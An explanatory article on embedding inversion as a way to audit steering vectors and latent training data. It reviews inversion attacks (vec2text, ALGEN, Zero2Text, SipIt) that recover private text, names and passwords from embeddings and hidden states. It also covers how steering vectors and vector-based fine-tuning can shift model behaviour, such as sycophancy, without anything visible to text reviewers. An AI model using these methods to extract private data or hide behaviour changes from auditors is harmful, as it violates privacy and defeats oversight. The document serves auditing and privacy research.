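# Embedding inversion as a way to audit latent training examples and steering vectors

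## What is embedding inversion, and why would an auditor want it?

Embedding inversion reconstructs text from a vector, a list of numbers that a language model has computed. A search service stores one vector for every document it holds, and a chatbot computes hundreds for every sentence it writes. A person can't interpret the individual numbers, but inversion finds either the words that produced the vector or words that would produce a similar one.

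An attacker who has copied a company's stored vectors wants to recover the private documents they were made from. An auditor checks what a model learned from and what controls its behaviour, which includes examining parts of the system that were never text. Most measurements of inversion's accuracy come from research on the attack. They don't necessarily apply to audits, because some of the vectors an auditor most wants to understand have no original text to recover.

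### From text to vectors

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that adapts a trained network to a task or style. A large language model is a neural network whose basic task is to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks.

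Each token starts as a vector from a lookup table. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an update from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds it to the vector at the current position. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Because layers add information from the preceding words, by the middle of the stack the hidden state for "bank" will differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

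Many applications need one vector for a whole text. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, describe the usual construction. A model computes hidden states h₁, …, hₙ for the n tokens of a text x, then collapses them into a single vector Φ(x), either by keeping only the last one or by averaging:

Φ(x) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The result is an embedding. It has the same length for a three-word query and for a page of a contract. The standard way to compare two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity,

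cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Developers train embedding models so that texts with related meanings get a high value, and this is what makes search by meaning possible.

An embedding of a short text is large enough to store the exact wording, though it may still lose some of it, as a summary would. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* gives the arithmetic for a sentence of 32 tokens, or around 25 words. The sentence fits into perhaps 150 bytes, while an embedding of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 24,576 bits, or about 3 kilobytes.

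### Vectors that no text produced

Embeddings and hidden states come from a text, so inverting them has a right answer, even if no one can find it. A steering vector, by contrast, is a vector that someone adds to a model's hidden states while the model runs, to push its behaviour in some direction. Such interventions are generally called *activation engineering*. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early version that needed only two prompts, one expressing love and one expressing hate. Subtracting one prompt's hidden state from the other's gives a vector for the contrast between them.

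Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds. They took multiple-choice questions about a behaviour and made two copies of each, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and one ending in the letter of the opposite answer. They recorded the hidden state at that letter in both copies and averaged the differences. In the general form that Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, give, with D₊ for the responses that show the behaviour and D₋ for those that do not, the vector and its use are

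v = mean of h over D₊ − mean of h over D₋

h′ = h + αv

where h is a hidden state at the chosen layer, h′ is the altered hidden state that the later layers receive, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. Recent work still uses the recipe: *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds αv at layer 40 and at every token position.

The effects can be large. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, about eating only dessert at every meal. The model called it a great idea when they added a sycophancy vector, and declined to recommend the diet when they subtracted the vector. They also tested corrigibility, here the willingness to accept changes from its developers, on a larger Llama 2. Adding a corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. The probability also rose, from 0.79 to 0.93, when written instructions already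 asked for corrigibility, so the vector had an effect beyond that of the instructions. The method is less reliable in other cases. For example, adding the sycophancy vector did not help on multiple-choice questions, where the score fell from 0.63 to 0.60.

A latent training example is a training input made of vectors that either were never text or were altered after being converted from text. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes models on input vectors that an optimiser has adjusted to be more useful for training, without requiring that they still correspond to words. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) perturbs the embeddings of chatbot answers to create new pairs of preferred and rejected answers without writing any. Those pairs are then used to train a reward model, which scores answers when developers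 teach a chatbot what people prefer.

Ordinary review covers text. Reviewers of training data read samples, search for keywords or run filters over documents, and reviewers of prompts read the standing instructions and the user's messages. Neither will find a steering vector, because it is added partway through the model's computation. The log of the dessert conversation would show a neutral question and a flattering answer, with nothing to explain the flattery. Tao and colleagues' preference pairs contain no text. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the tokens the model must predict are still those of the original web text, so a reviewer can read them, but they don't show how the optimiser changed the inputs.

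Chen and colleagues show how the two can combine. They add steering vectors to hidden states during fine-tuning and remove them before the model goes into use, so any remaining effect must be in the weights. On a set of school mathematics problems, a small model reached 59.1% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and 62.9% when a fixed steering vector was added. Random vectors lowered accuracy to 54.8%, which suggests that the gain depended on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the hidden states. The training texts and test prompts were the same in all these runs, so a reviewer who read them all would find no difference. The change here was an improvement, and Chen and colleagues tested only reasoning and code, but the procedure does not look specific to welcome behaviours. Inversion would need the steering vector, which an auditor who receives only the finished weights does not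 have.

### Which text made it, which text would make it, and what it does

The idea of inversion came to text from computer vision. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to know how much of a photograph survives inside an image-recognition network. They took the vector Φ₀ that the network had computed from a photograph, started from random noise, and adjusted the pixels x step by step to minimise

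‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x).

The first term measures how far the new image's vector lies from the target. The function R penalises images that look unlike natural photographs, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Near the network's output, the search returned several visibly different pictures that were "practically equivalent" to the network. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the penalty much weaker, the vectors still matched very closely, but the pictures barely resembled anything natural.

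So an input that would produce this vector isn't necessarily the one that did. There can be many such inputs, and some may be gibberish. Readable output is also partly due to the penalty R, which adds an assumption about what inputs normally look like that doesn't come from the vector.

Other researchers soon replaced the search with a trained network. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to map vectors back to images, and recovered colours and rough outlines even from the probabilities a classifier assigns to its categories.

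Song and Raghunathan extended the problem to text in 2020 and treated it as an attack on privacy. An attacker with full access to the embedding model searches for words whose embedding is close to the target. An attacker who can only submit texts and collect their embeddings trains a model on many such pairs to predict words from a new embedding. These attacks recovered between 50% and 70% of the input words, as an unordered set. Such a set can reveal a name or an illness, but not who paid whom. Song and Raghunathan left recovering exact sequences as an open problem. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, moved from word sets to generating whole sentences, and later that year a method called vec2text recovered many short texts word for word.

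All of this work tried to recover a source text. A steering vector has no source text, because it is produced by subtraction and averaging. An auditor can still look for the text that would come closest to producing it, and a good match would show what the vector resembles. But the auditor ultimately needs to know what the vector does to a model, and even an accurate description in words would not settle that without the layer, the strength and the model. In the smaller Llama 2 model, steering worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours. Chen and colleagues found that adding vectors at the middle layer during fine-tuning helped Qwen models but did little for a Llama model, which gained more at other depths. They also found that adding the vector again at run time, to a model already trained with it, removed the gain.

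An auditor could test the vector directly, without turning it into text, by adding it to the model and observing how the model behaves. This test should probably come first, but it shows only the behaviours that the chosen prompts bring out. For example, a vector that matters only when a conversation turns to one particular company may pass every test that leaves the company out. Inversion might help by suggesting what to test for.

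### Scoring a reconstruction

When a source text exists, researchers score a reconstruction by comparing it with the source, usually with four measures. For example, the original might be "transfer 500 pounds to Anna" and inversion might return "transfer 900 pounds to Anna".

Exact match is the share of reconstructions identical to their originals, often ignoring capital letters and stray spaces. This one fails.

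BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures what share of the reconstruction's runs of one, two, three and four words also occur in the original. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score of outputs shorter than the original. Here four of five single words match, two of four pairs, one of three triples and neither of the two runs of four. Because no run of four matches, the plain score is zero, so researchers usually smooth the counts for single sentences. Adding one to both the matches and the total for runs of two or more words gives 0.53. An error lowers the score more in a short sentence than in a long one. One wrong number in the middle of a twenty-word sentence leaves BLEU at 0.86 without smoothing.

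ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It computes the share of each text that this sequence covers, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two shares.

BERTScore drops the demand for identical words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compute a hidden state for every token in both texts, match each token to its most similar counterpart by cosine similarity, and average the results in both directions:

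R = average over original tokens of the best match in the reconstruction

P = average over reconstructed tokens of the best match in the original

F = 2PR / (P + R)

| Measure | What it compares | Score for the invented pair |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | the whole text | 0 |
| BLEU, smoothed | runs of one to four words | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-L | longest shared sequence of words | 0.80 |
| BERTScore | similarity of tokens in context | probably near the top of its scale |

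The last entry is an expectation, since the value depends on the model used to compute the score. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) supports it, reporting that BERTScore does not penalise many substitutions of numbers, dates and pronouns. Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range, so a high score can indicate less similarity than it appears to. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version in which zero is the average score of randomly paired sentences.

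The only wrong word in the invented pair is the one a bank would care about. ROUGE-L can also be too low when a reconstruction gets the important details right. "Send Anna £500" preserves the sum and the recipient but scores 0.25.

Published results show the same gap between similarity and accuracy. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) inverted embeddings of short instructions from a commercial OpenAI model. They recovered 24.5% exactly, with a BERTScore of 95.1 out of 100. In one illustrative pair, a question about early warning signs of diabetes in adults becomes a question about symptoms and treatment. They did not separately measure how often names or numbers survived, and they caution against treating the similarity scores as such a measure.

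Comparing vectors instead of texts does not remove the difficulty. A re-embedding check feeds the reconstructed text back through the original model and measures how close the new vector is to the target. In The Gradient's essay, an early inversion model usually found the topic but got most of the words wrong, yet its outputs still reached a cosine similarity of about 0.97. Numbers may be especially easy to miss. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on financial statements, where 2% growth and 20% growth mean very different things, and found that the models generally struggled to capture such details. The vec2text experiments never found two texts with the same embedding, but if the sentences about 500 and 900 pounds get nearly the same vector, a high similarity is weak evidence for either sum.

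An auditor who cares about sums, names or dates therefore has to score them separately, by listing the facts in the original text and counting how many the inverted text reproduces correctly. This check doesn't work for a steering vector, because it has no original text.

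## How is a sentence reconstructed from its embedding?

### Room for the text

An embedding has room for far more information than a short text contains. Even at 16 bits per number, a vector of 768 numbers holds 12,288 bits. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each token takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, so a text of 32 tokens needs only about 480 bits. By this count, the vector has room for about 820 tokens. Real text needs even less space, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense.

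But a vector with enough bits to store the text may still not store it. An embedding model could give every text about bank transfers the same vector, and that vector would still have 12,288 bits. Or the model could give different wordings different vectors, but with differences too small for any known method to use.

*Memory Tokens* (2025) shows that a single input vector can make a language model with fixed weights generate a chosen text word for word. An optimiser adjusts the vector over many rounds for that one text. An ordinary embedding model, trained for search, computes its vector in one pass. To find out how much wording such a vector keeps, researchers have to try to recover the text from it.

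### Guess, re-embed, correct

Given a target embedding e and an embedding model Φ, the task is to find the text whose own embedding lies closest to e:

x̂ = the text x that maximises cos(Φ(x), e)

There are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible sequences of 32 tokens, too many to try. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, a method that starts from a guess and improves it. Vec2text needs only black-box access to the embedding model, meaning that the user can submit texts and see their embeddings but not the model's weights.

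Morris and colleagues trained T5, a fairly small language model, to guess a passage from its embedding. They used 5 million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens and embedded with GTR-base, an open text-retrieval model that represents each passage as 768 numbers. On new passages from the same collection, the guess usually had many of the right words but never matched a whole passage.

Next, the method embeds the guess with the embedding model, which gives a second vector ê. The difference e − ê contains information about how the guess differs from the original sentence.

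A second T5 model, the corrector, takes as input the target e, the guess's embedding ê, the difference e − ê and the guess's tokens. Because T5 expects a sequence of vectors, a small network expands each of the first three inputs into 16 vectors. For a 32-token guess, the corrector receives 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 vectors, from which it writes a new version of the text. It is trained only on correcting first guesses, but in use the method embeds each new version and runs the corrector again, up to 50 times.

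One of the paper's examples is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had his name right but described him only as an artist, born in Erlangen on 11 August 1974. The second corrected the profession and the year but had the wrong day and gave the town as Egeland. The third had every fact right and was missing only a comma, which the fourth added. The second guess already had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target, so an auditor who relied only on the re-embedding check could easily have accepted the wrong day and town.

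The last component is a beam search over whole texts. At each step, the method generates b corrections of each of the b best versions so far, embeds all b² results, and keeps the b whose embeddings are closest to the target. The beam search made a large difference to exact recovery on the Wikipedia passages. In the table, BLEU and token F1 are both out of 100. Token F1 measures how many tokens the two texts share, regardless of order.

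| Stage | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 31.9 | 67 | 0% |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 80 | 0% |
| 20 corrections | 83.9 | 96 | 40.2% |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 97 | 40.6% |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 97.3 | 99 | 92.0% |

The search takes a lot of computation. With b = 8, the widest beam Morris and colleagues tried, it embeds 64 candidates in each of 50 rounds, or 3,200 for a single text. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, ran vec2text at these settings and counted an average of 3,144.

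Two further experiments suggest that the recovered wording comes from the vector. In one, Morris and colleagues trained a corrector without the embedding of its latest attempt. After 50 rounds without beam search, it recovered 4.2% of texts exactly, against 52.0% for a corrector given that embedding. In the other, they replaced the first guess with random tokens. After 20 rounds, the method still recovered 50.0% exactly, close to the 51.6% it reached from its usual first guess.

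### How far the 92% carries

Recovering 92% of texts exactly was a large advance in 2023, since Song and Raghunathan's earlier word-set method and Li, Xu and Song's sentence generator both recovered none of the same passages exactly. But the conditions were favourable, because all the test passages were 32 tokens long and came from the same collection as the training data, and the search could query the embedding model thousands of times per text.

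Recovery was lower for a commercial model, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The full search exactly recovered 60.9% of web passages of up to 32 tokens, but only 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens, although token F1 on the longer passages was still 84. By the counting argument, an 81-token text would fill only a small part of this model's 1,536-number embedding, so lack of room does not explain why longer texts are hard to recover. It remains unclear whether the embedding has lost the wording or vec2text fails to extract it.

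Reconstruction also gets worse with length on texts from other sources. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on a standard set of search collections without retraining it. On questions from the website Quora, which average 16 tokens, BLEU was 95.5 and 66% of reconstructions were exact. BLEU fell to 59.6 on web passages averaging 72 tokens, and to 14.5 on news texts of 128 tokens. These collections also differ in subject and style, so length may not explain all of the decline.

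In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurements with the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released. They recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly, compared with 92.0% originally, and 8.1% of the 81-token passages. They did not train their own models, so the results confirm how well the released models perform, but not that someone else could train equally good ones.

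Morris and colleagues had not released their 32-token model for OpenAI embeddings, so Seputis and colleagues tested the 128-token version on 32-token passages. It recovered 4.8% of them exactly, compared with the 60.9% reported for the 32-token model. They concluded that vec2text works best on texts as long as its training examples.

That can't be the full explanation, because the same 128-token model scored a BLEU of 95.1 on the much shorter Quora questions. The difference may be that Quora questions are complete, whereas a web passage cut at 32 tokens usually stops mid-sentence, which would be rare in training data made up of longer passages. Seputis and colleagues had no clear explanation for the poor result at 32 tokens. Their scores on other collections were also often below the original ones, with a BLEU of 8.6 instead of 22.8 on biomedical texts, for example. They suspect the cause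 is differences in model versions and in the original samples, some of which contained as few as 90 texts.

They also tried to reconstruct passwords from a real leak, which have little or no meaning for an embedding to capture. The 128-token model recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, so embeddings can preserve some spelling as well as meaning. The 32-token model for GTR-base recovered none.

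### Newer embedding models

Elaasar and Lopes retrained vec2text for two newer commercial embedding models and for GTR-base, using web passages of up to 128 tokens. They tested it on five kinds of text, with 800 samples of each. Each sample was 60 to 80 characters long, which is probably 15 to 20 tokens for ordinary prose. The method could make up to five corrections and did not use beam search over whole texts. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

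| Text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health-related texts are questions to a chatbot, selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine", not medical records. Many probably follow the same few patterns, which would make them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how often their system would succeed without the correct embedding, so it is hard to know how much of the 47.4% came from the embedding and how much from T5's familiarity with common questions.

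Code had the worst reconstructions with all three models. In one example, the reconstruction of a one-line Python function that adds two numbers had renamed parameters and was missing the addition. The reconstructed function would not run, whereas a paraphrase of an English question may still be useful to a reader.

Exact recovery was highest for the embedding model with the longest vectors (1,536 numbers) and lowest for the one with the shortest (768). This fits the idea that a longer vector keeps more of a sentence's wording, but the three models also differ in their training. Varying the vector length within one model would be a better test.

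The 9.0% for Wikipedia passages isn't directly comparable with the original 92%, although both come from GTR-base. The original search ran for 50 rounds with a beam, while the new one ran for at most five without. In the original experiment, exact recovery without a beam was zero after one correction and 40.2% after 20, so five would presumably have given something in between. The original inverter was also trained on 32-token passages from the same collection as the test passages, while Elaasar and Lopes trained theirs on longer passages from the web. The newer study's shorter test texts and more lenient matching rule should have raised its score. Elaasar and Lopes say their figures are not a matched replication. The gap therefore doesn't show that the original result was wrong. Their results also don't show that newer embedding models are safer, since both commercial models leaked more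 than GTR-base under the same attack.

### Working with fewer pairs

Vec2text learns from texts paired with their embeddings. These pairs are cheap to produce when the embedding model is publicly available. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens each with OpenAI at $35 in 2023 prices. Training is the larger burden because each embedding model needs its own inverter. The slowest of the original models took about two days to train on four graphics processors, and Elaasar and Lopes estimate that training their three models took 773 processor-hours in total.

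Pairs of texts and embeddings are harder to get for an attacker who has only stolen vectors and a few of the matching texts than for an auditor with access to the embedding model, who can produce as many as needed. Methods that need fewer pairs therefore mostly help attackers, though they could also spare an auditor from training a new inverter for every model.

ZSinvert, a method from 2025, reconstructs text without a separate inverter. It applies the same search procedure, called adversarial decoding, to any embedding model. A language model proposes text, and the search favours candidates whose embeddings are close to the target embedding. A correction model then improves the result. The search still has to query the embedding model.

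Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, do the expensive training on an embedding model of the attacker's own. They take 150,000 public texts, embed them with this local model and train a decoder to turn its embeddings back into text. To attack a different embedding model, they need a small number of leaked pairs from it. They embed the leaked texts locally as well and fit a matrix W that converts one kind of embedding into the other. If the rows of V are the leaked embeddings and the rows of A are the local embeddings of the same texts, W minimises

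‖VW − A‖²

and the solution is W = V⁺A, where V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of V. Each stolen embedding e then becomes eW, which the decoder turns into text. There is no further training and no querying.

With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN's ROUGE-L score was between 38 and 46 out of 100, depending on the embedding model. Vec2text scored below 20 when trained on only the same pairs. The decoder seems to be ALGEN's main limit, since ALGEN scored only 54 even on embeddings from its own local model.

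Chen, Xu and Bjerva also describe an attack with a single leaked pair as partially successful, with a ROUGE-L of about 10. Their formula suggests a less alarming reading. With one leaked embedding v and its local counterpart a, the conversion reduces to

eW = ((e · v) / (v · v)) a

The result always points along *a*, and only its length depends on the stolen embedding. The decoder therefore receives almost no information about the stolen text beyond its similarity to the leaked text. Random embeddings already scored 7. About 30 pairs were enough to score above 20, which is better evidence that the attack works with little data.

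Zero2Text uses no leaked pairs at all, but it must be able to query the embedding model during the attack. It builds the text one token at a time:

1. A language model proposes up to 1,000 varied next tokens for each partial text.
2. A local embedding model embeds the resulting candidates, and a matrix W converts their embeddings into estimates of what the target model would produce.
3. The method sends the most promising candidates to the target model and collects their true embeddings. The number sent shrinks as the text grows.
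4. It refits W to all the true embeddings collected so far, then rescores every candidate by how natural the text is and how close its estimated embedding is to the target. The ten best continue to the next round.

The refitting in the last step uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries in W. If the rows of L are the local embeddings and the rows of T are the true ones,

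W = (LᵀL + λI)⁻¹ LᵀT

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty gives the equation a unique solution even when the method has collected only a few embeddings.

Kim and colleagues report a ROUGE-L of 19 to 26 on web passages across four embedding models. In one example, the source text described BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation. The reconstruction got the name and purpose right but added that BACnet was the most widely used protocol in the industry, which wasn't in the source.

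Zero2Text did better than its rivals in this test, but Kim and colleagues gave the other methods 1,000 pairs each, from a different collection than the test passages. ALGEN scored between 14 and 16 under these conditions, compared with 38 to 46 when the pairs and test texts came from the same collection. Vec2text scored 8 to 9, but it had only a tiny fraction of its usual training data. The comparison applies to an attacker who knows little about the stolen texts, and it doesn't show that Zero2Text is more accurate than a fully trained vec2text.

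Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, reconstructs text without querying the embedding model during the attack. The network starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over several passes, predicting all positions at once in each pass. The embedding sets how each layer rescales and shifts its hidden states. In a self-correcting variant, the network blanks out its least confident 5% of tokens after each pass and predicts them again. Xiao trained the network to predict randomly hidden tokens in 2 million texts from the remaining tokens and the embedding. Each embedding model still needs its own network and training pairs.

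Xiao first announced that 81.3% of tokens were correct, but the later version of the paper explains that this was accuracy on the training data. The best exact-match rate was 13.1%. Xiao also re-embedded reconstructions of one sentence in ten languages. With the best decoding method for each embedding model, their average cosine similarity to the target was between 0.59 and 0.72. Xiao attributes the lower accuracy to the lack of feedback, since the network's text is never re-embedded and compared with the target. This agrees with the vec2text experiment in which removing feedback cut exact matches from 52.0% to 4.2%.

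| Method | Pairs needed in advance | Embedding queries per text | Best-case accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | 5 million | about 3,100 with the full search | 92% exact match |
| ALGEN | up to 1,000, plus 150,000 public texts | none | ROUGE-L 46 |
| Zero2Text | none | about 2,200 | ROUGE-L 26 with the standard local model |
| Masked diffusion | 2 million | none | 13.1% exact match |

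The accuracy figures come from different texts and embedding models, so small differences between them mean little. Which method needs fewer queries depends on how many vectors someone wants to invert. For a single text, Zero2Text needs far fewer than any method that must first collect millions of pairs. For 10,000 texts, it would need about 22 million queries, while masked diffusion would need only the 2 million used for training.

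*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the published reconstruction attacks and finds that, besides the vector itself, all of them need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked text-embedding pairs. An auditor who can query the model has little reason to choose a method that doesn't use its feedback, and on current evidence a fully trained vec2text is the most accurate choice for short texts.

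### What disappears first

Reconstructions lose exact wording before they lose vocabulary. On the 81-token passages, vec2text recovered most of the tokens but reproduced only 8.0% of the texts exactly. Morris and colleagues found that vec2text generally recovers common words better than rare ones, but it often gets brackets and dashes wrong even though they were very frequent in the training data.

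Reconstruction can also drop small qualifying words. For instance, the GTR-base reconstruction of Elaasar and Lopes's diabetes question kept the early warning signs but lost "in adults". This barely changes the topic, but a similar omission could matter a great deal if the text were an instruction to a model and the missing words limited when it applied.

Inversion can recover most of the names in a text even when it doesn't reproduce the text exactly. Morris and colleagues used Vec2text to invert the embeddings of 32-token extracts from hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' details with invented names. It recovered 94% of first names, 95% of surnames and 89% of full names, but reproduced only 26% of the extracts exactly. General words such as "arrived" and "transferred" were the easiest medical content to recover, while specialised terms such as "hypoxic" and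 longer entries such as the time a treatment stopped were among the hardest. When a name did go wrong, the error could be too small and plausible for a reader without the original to suspect, as when the surname Arntson became Arpson.

The largest gap in these measurements is the accuracy of numbers. None of the studies measures how often sums, dates or doses survive when the reconstruction is not an exact match. An exact match gets every number right, so the numbers were correct in at least 92% of the texts under the favourable conditions of 2023. For the 81-token passages, exact matches guarantee this in only 8% of cases.

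## How much of a text survives in a language model's hidden states?

A language model's hidden state at the last token might hold the whole text, or only the part that helps predict the next token, since that is the model's basic task. In practice, how much of the text can be recovered depends mostly on whether someone has the hidden states for every position or only the last one.

### Different texts give different states

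Several steps inside a transformer lose information when taken alone. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales each hidden state to a standard size, so a vector and its double come out practically the same. Two different texts might therefore end in the same hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Their theorem concerns r(s; θ), the last layer's hidden state at the last token of a text s, in a model with weights θ. For any two texts up to the model's maximum length,

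s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

with probability one over the random weights from which training starts. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, so the number of possible texts is finite. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near each point. This rules out functions with corners. Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 well-known models and found that all are real-analytic.

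The proof starts with two texts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. Finding one choice of weights that gives the two texts different last states rules out the first case. If the texts end in different tokens, the proof uses weights that switch off the layers, so that the last state is just the last token's input vector plus a marker of its position. If they differ only earlier, it uses weights that make one attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions, copy the first differing token to the end. The weights that give this pair the same last state therefore form a set with no volume. There are finitely many pairs, so the same holds for all of them together, and randomly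 drawn weights fall outside such a set with probability one.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that training doesn't push the weights into the zero-volume set where different texts produce the same hidden state, because a gradient-descent step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but almost never flattens it into a set with no volume. Exceptions have to be built on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same input vector.

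A search for collisions in trained models compared 100,000 texts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same last-token state. The smallest distance between two states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. Another test added the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox to 10,000 random 50-token openings. The next word is "dog" whatever the opening, yet the last-token states were all distinct. So a state can carry traces of text that has no bearing on the next word.

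### Recovery with a state for every position

Nikolaou and colleagues used the theorem to build a recovery algorithm called SipIt. It requires the model's weights up to some layer and that layer's hidden state at every position of the text. Someone might have these states because a system cached them, or because one computer runs the first layers and sends the results to another.

SipIt relies on the fact that the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point:

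1. For the first position, it picks a token from the vocabulary, runs it through the model to the chosen layer and compares the result with the target state.
2. If the two match within a small tolerance, it accepts the token. Otherwise it tries another.
3. It moves to the next position, keeps the accepted tokens in front, and repeats the search.

For a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T × V tests. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token text needs about a million tests at worst. To reduce the number of tests, SipIt moves the input vector at the current position in the direction that brings the state closer to the target, then tries the nearest untried token.

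SipIt recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. SipIt also recovered every 10-token prompt from a version of Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, testing only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position. It can still identify the right token from a noisy state if the noise is less than half the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce at that position.

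This is much better than any result for sentence embeddings, but the task is much easier. Once the earlier tokens are known, each state has to identify only one more token, which takes about 16 bits in GPT-2, while a sentence embedding has to identify all the tokens at once.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower variant on GPT-2 Small. Their method also adjusts an input vector, but finishes adjusting it before looking for a matching token. On 10-token extracts from the web, it recovered 66.9% exactly with the baseline settings and 97.5% with the settings that used the most compute. They credit the improvement to checking up to 10,000 candidate tokens per position instead of 2,000. However, those settings also doubled the number of adjustment steps, and in a separate test the extra steps alone brought the rate to about 84%. On a shared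 set of 100 prompts, SipIt was more accurate (100% against 96%) and about 47 times faster.

The variant is mainly useful for detecting errors. After choosing the tokens, Słowikowski and Majewski run them through the model and add up the squared differences from the target states. For a correct text, the total stays around 10⁻¹¹, which is rounding error. If a token is wrong, the total jumps, and by the end of the text it is roughly ten orders of magnitude higher. Because every position has its own target state, the jump also shows where the first error occurred. This makes re-embedding a far more useful check here than for sentence embeddings, where wrong facts can lower the score only slightly.

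The tokens that failed most often were "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski argue that the input vectors of common words lie close together, so a small error in the adjusted vector leads to the wrong word, while names and digits are easier to separate. But they count failures instead of giving a failure rate for each token, and common words would probably have the most failures even if all tokens were equally hard to recover.

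### Recovery from the last state alone

The theorem applies to the last state by itself, so in principle that one vector identifies the whole text. SipIt can't recover the text from it, because it needs the earlier states to test tokens one at a time. An exhaustive search would have to test whole texts, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. With all the intermediate states, SipIt needs at most about a million tests for a text of that length. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for inverting the last state alone to future work.

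Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained a network to approximately reconstruct a text from the hidden state of its last token. A small adapter converts that state into several vectors of the kind that a second language model normally receives as input, and the second model then writes out the text. They trained only the adapter, using 640,000 Wikipedia extracts paired with their states, and trained a separate one for each text length.

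All scores in the table run from 0 to 1. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the two texts share, regardless of order. GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model, rated how well the names and details matched and whether the topic was the same.

| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Names and details | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
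| 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
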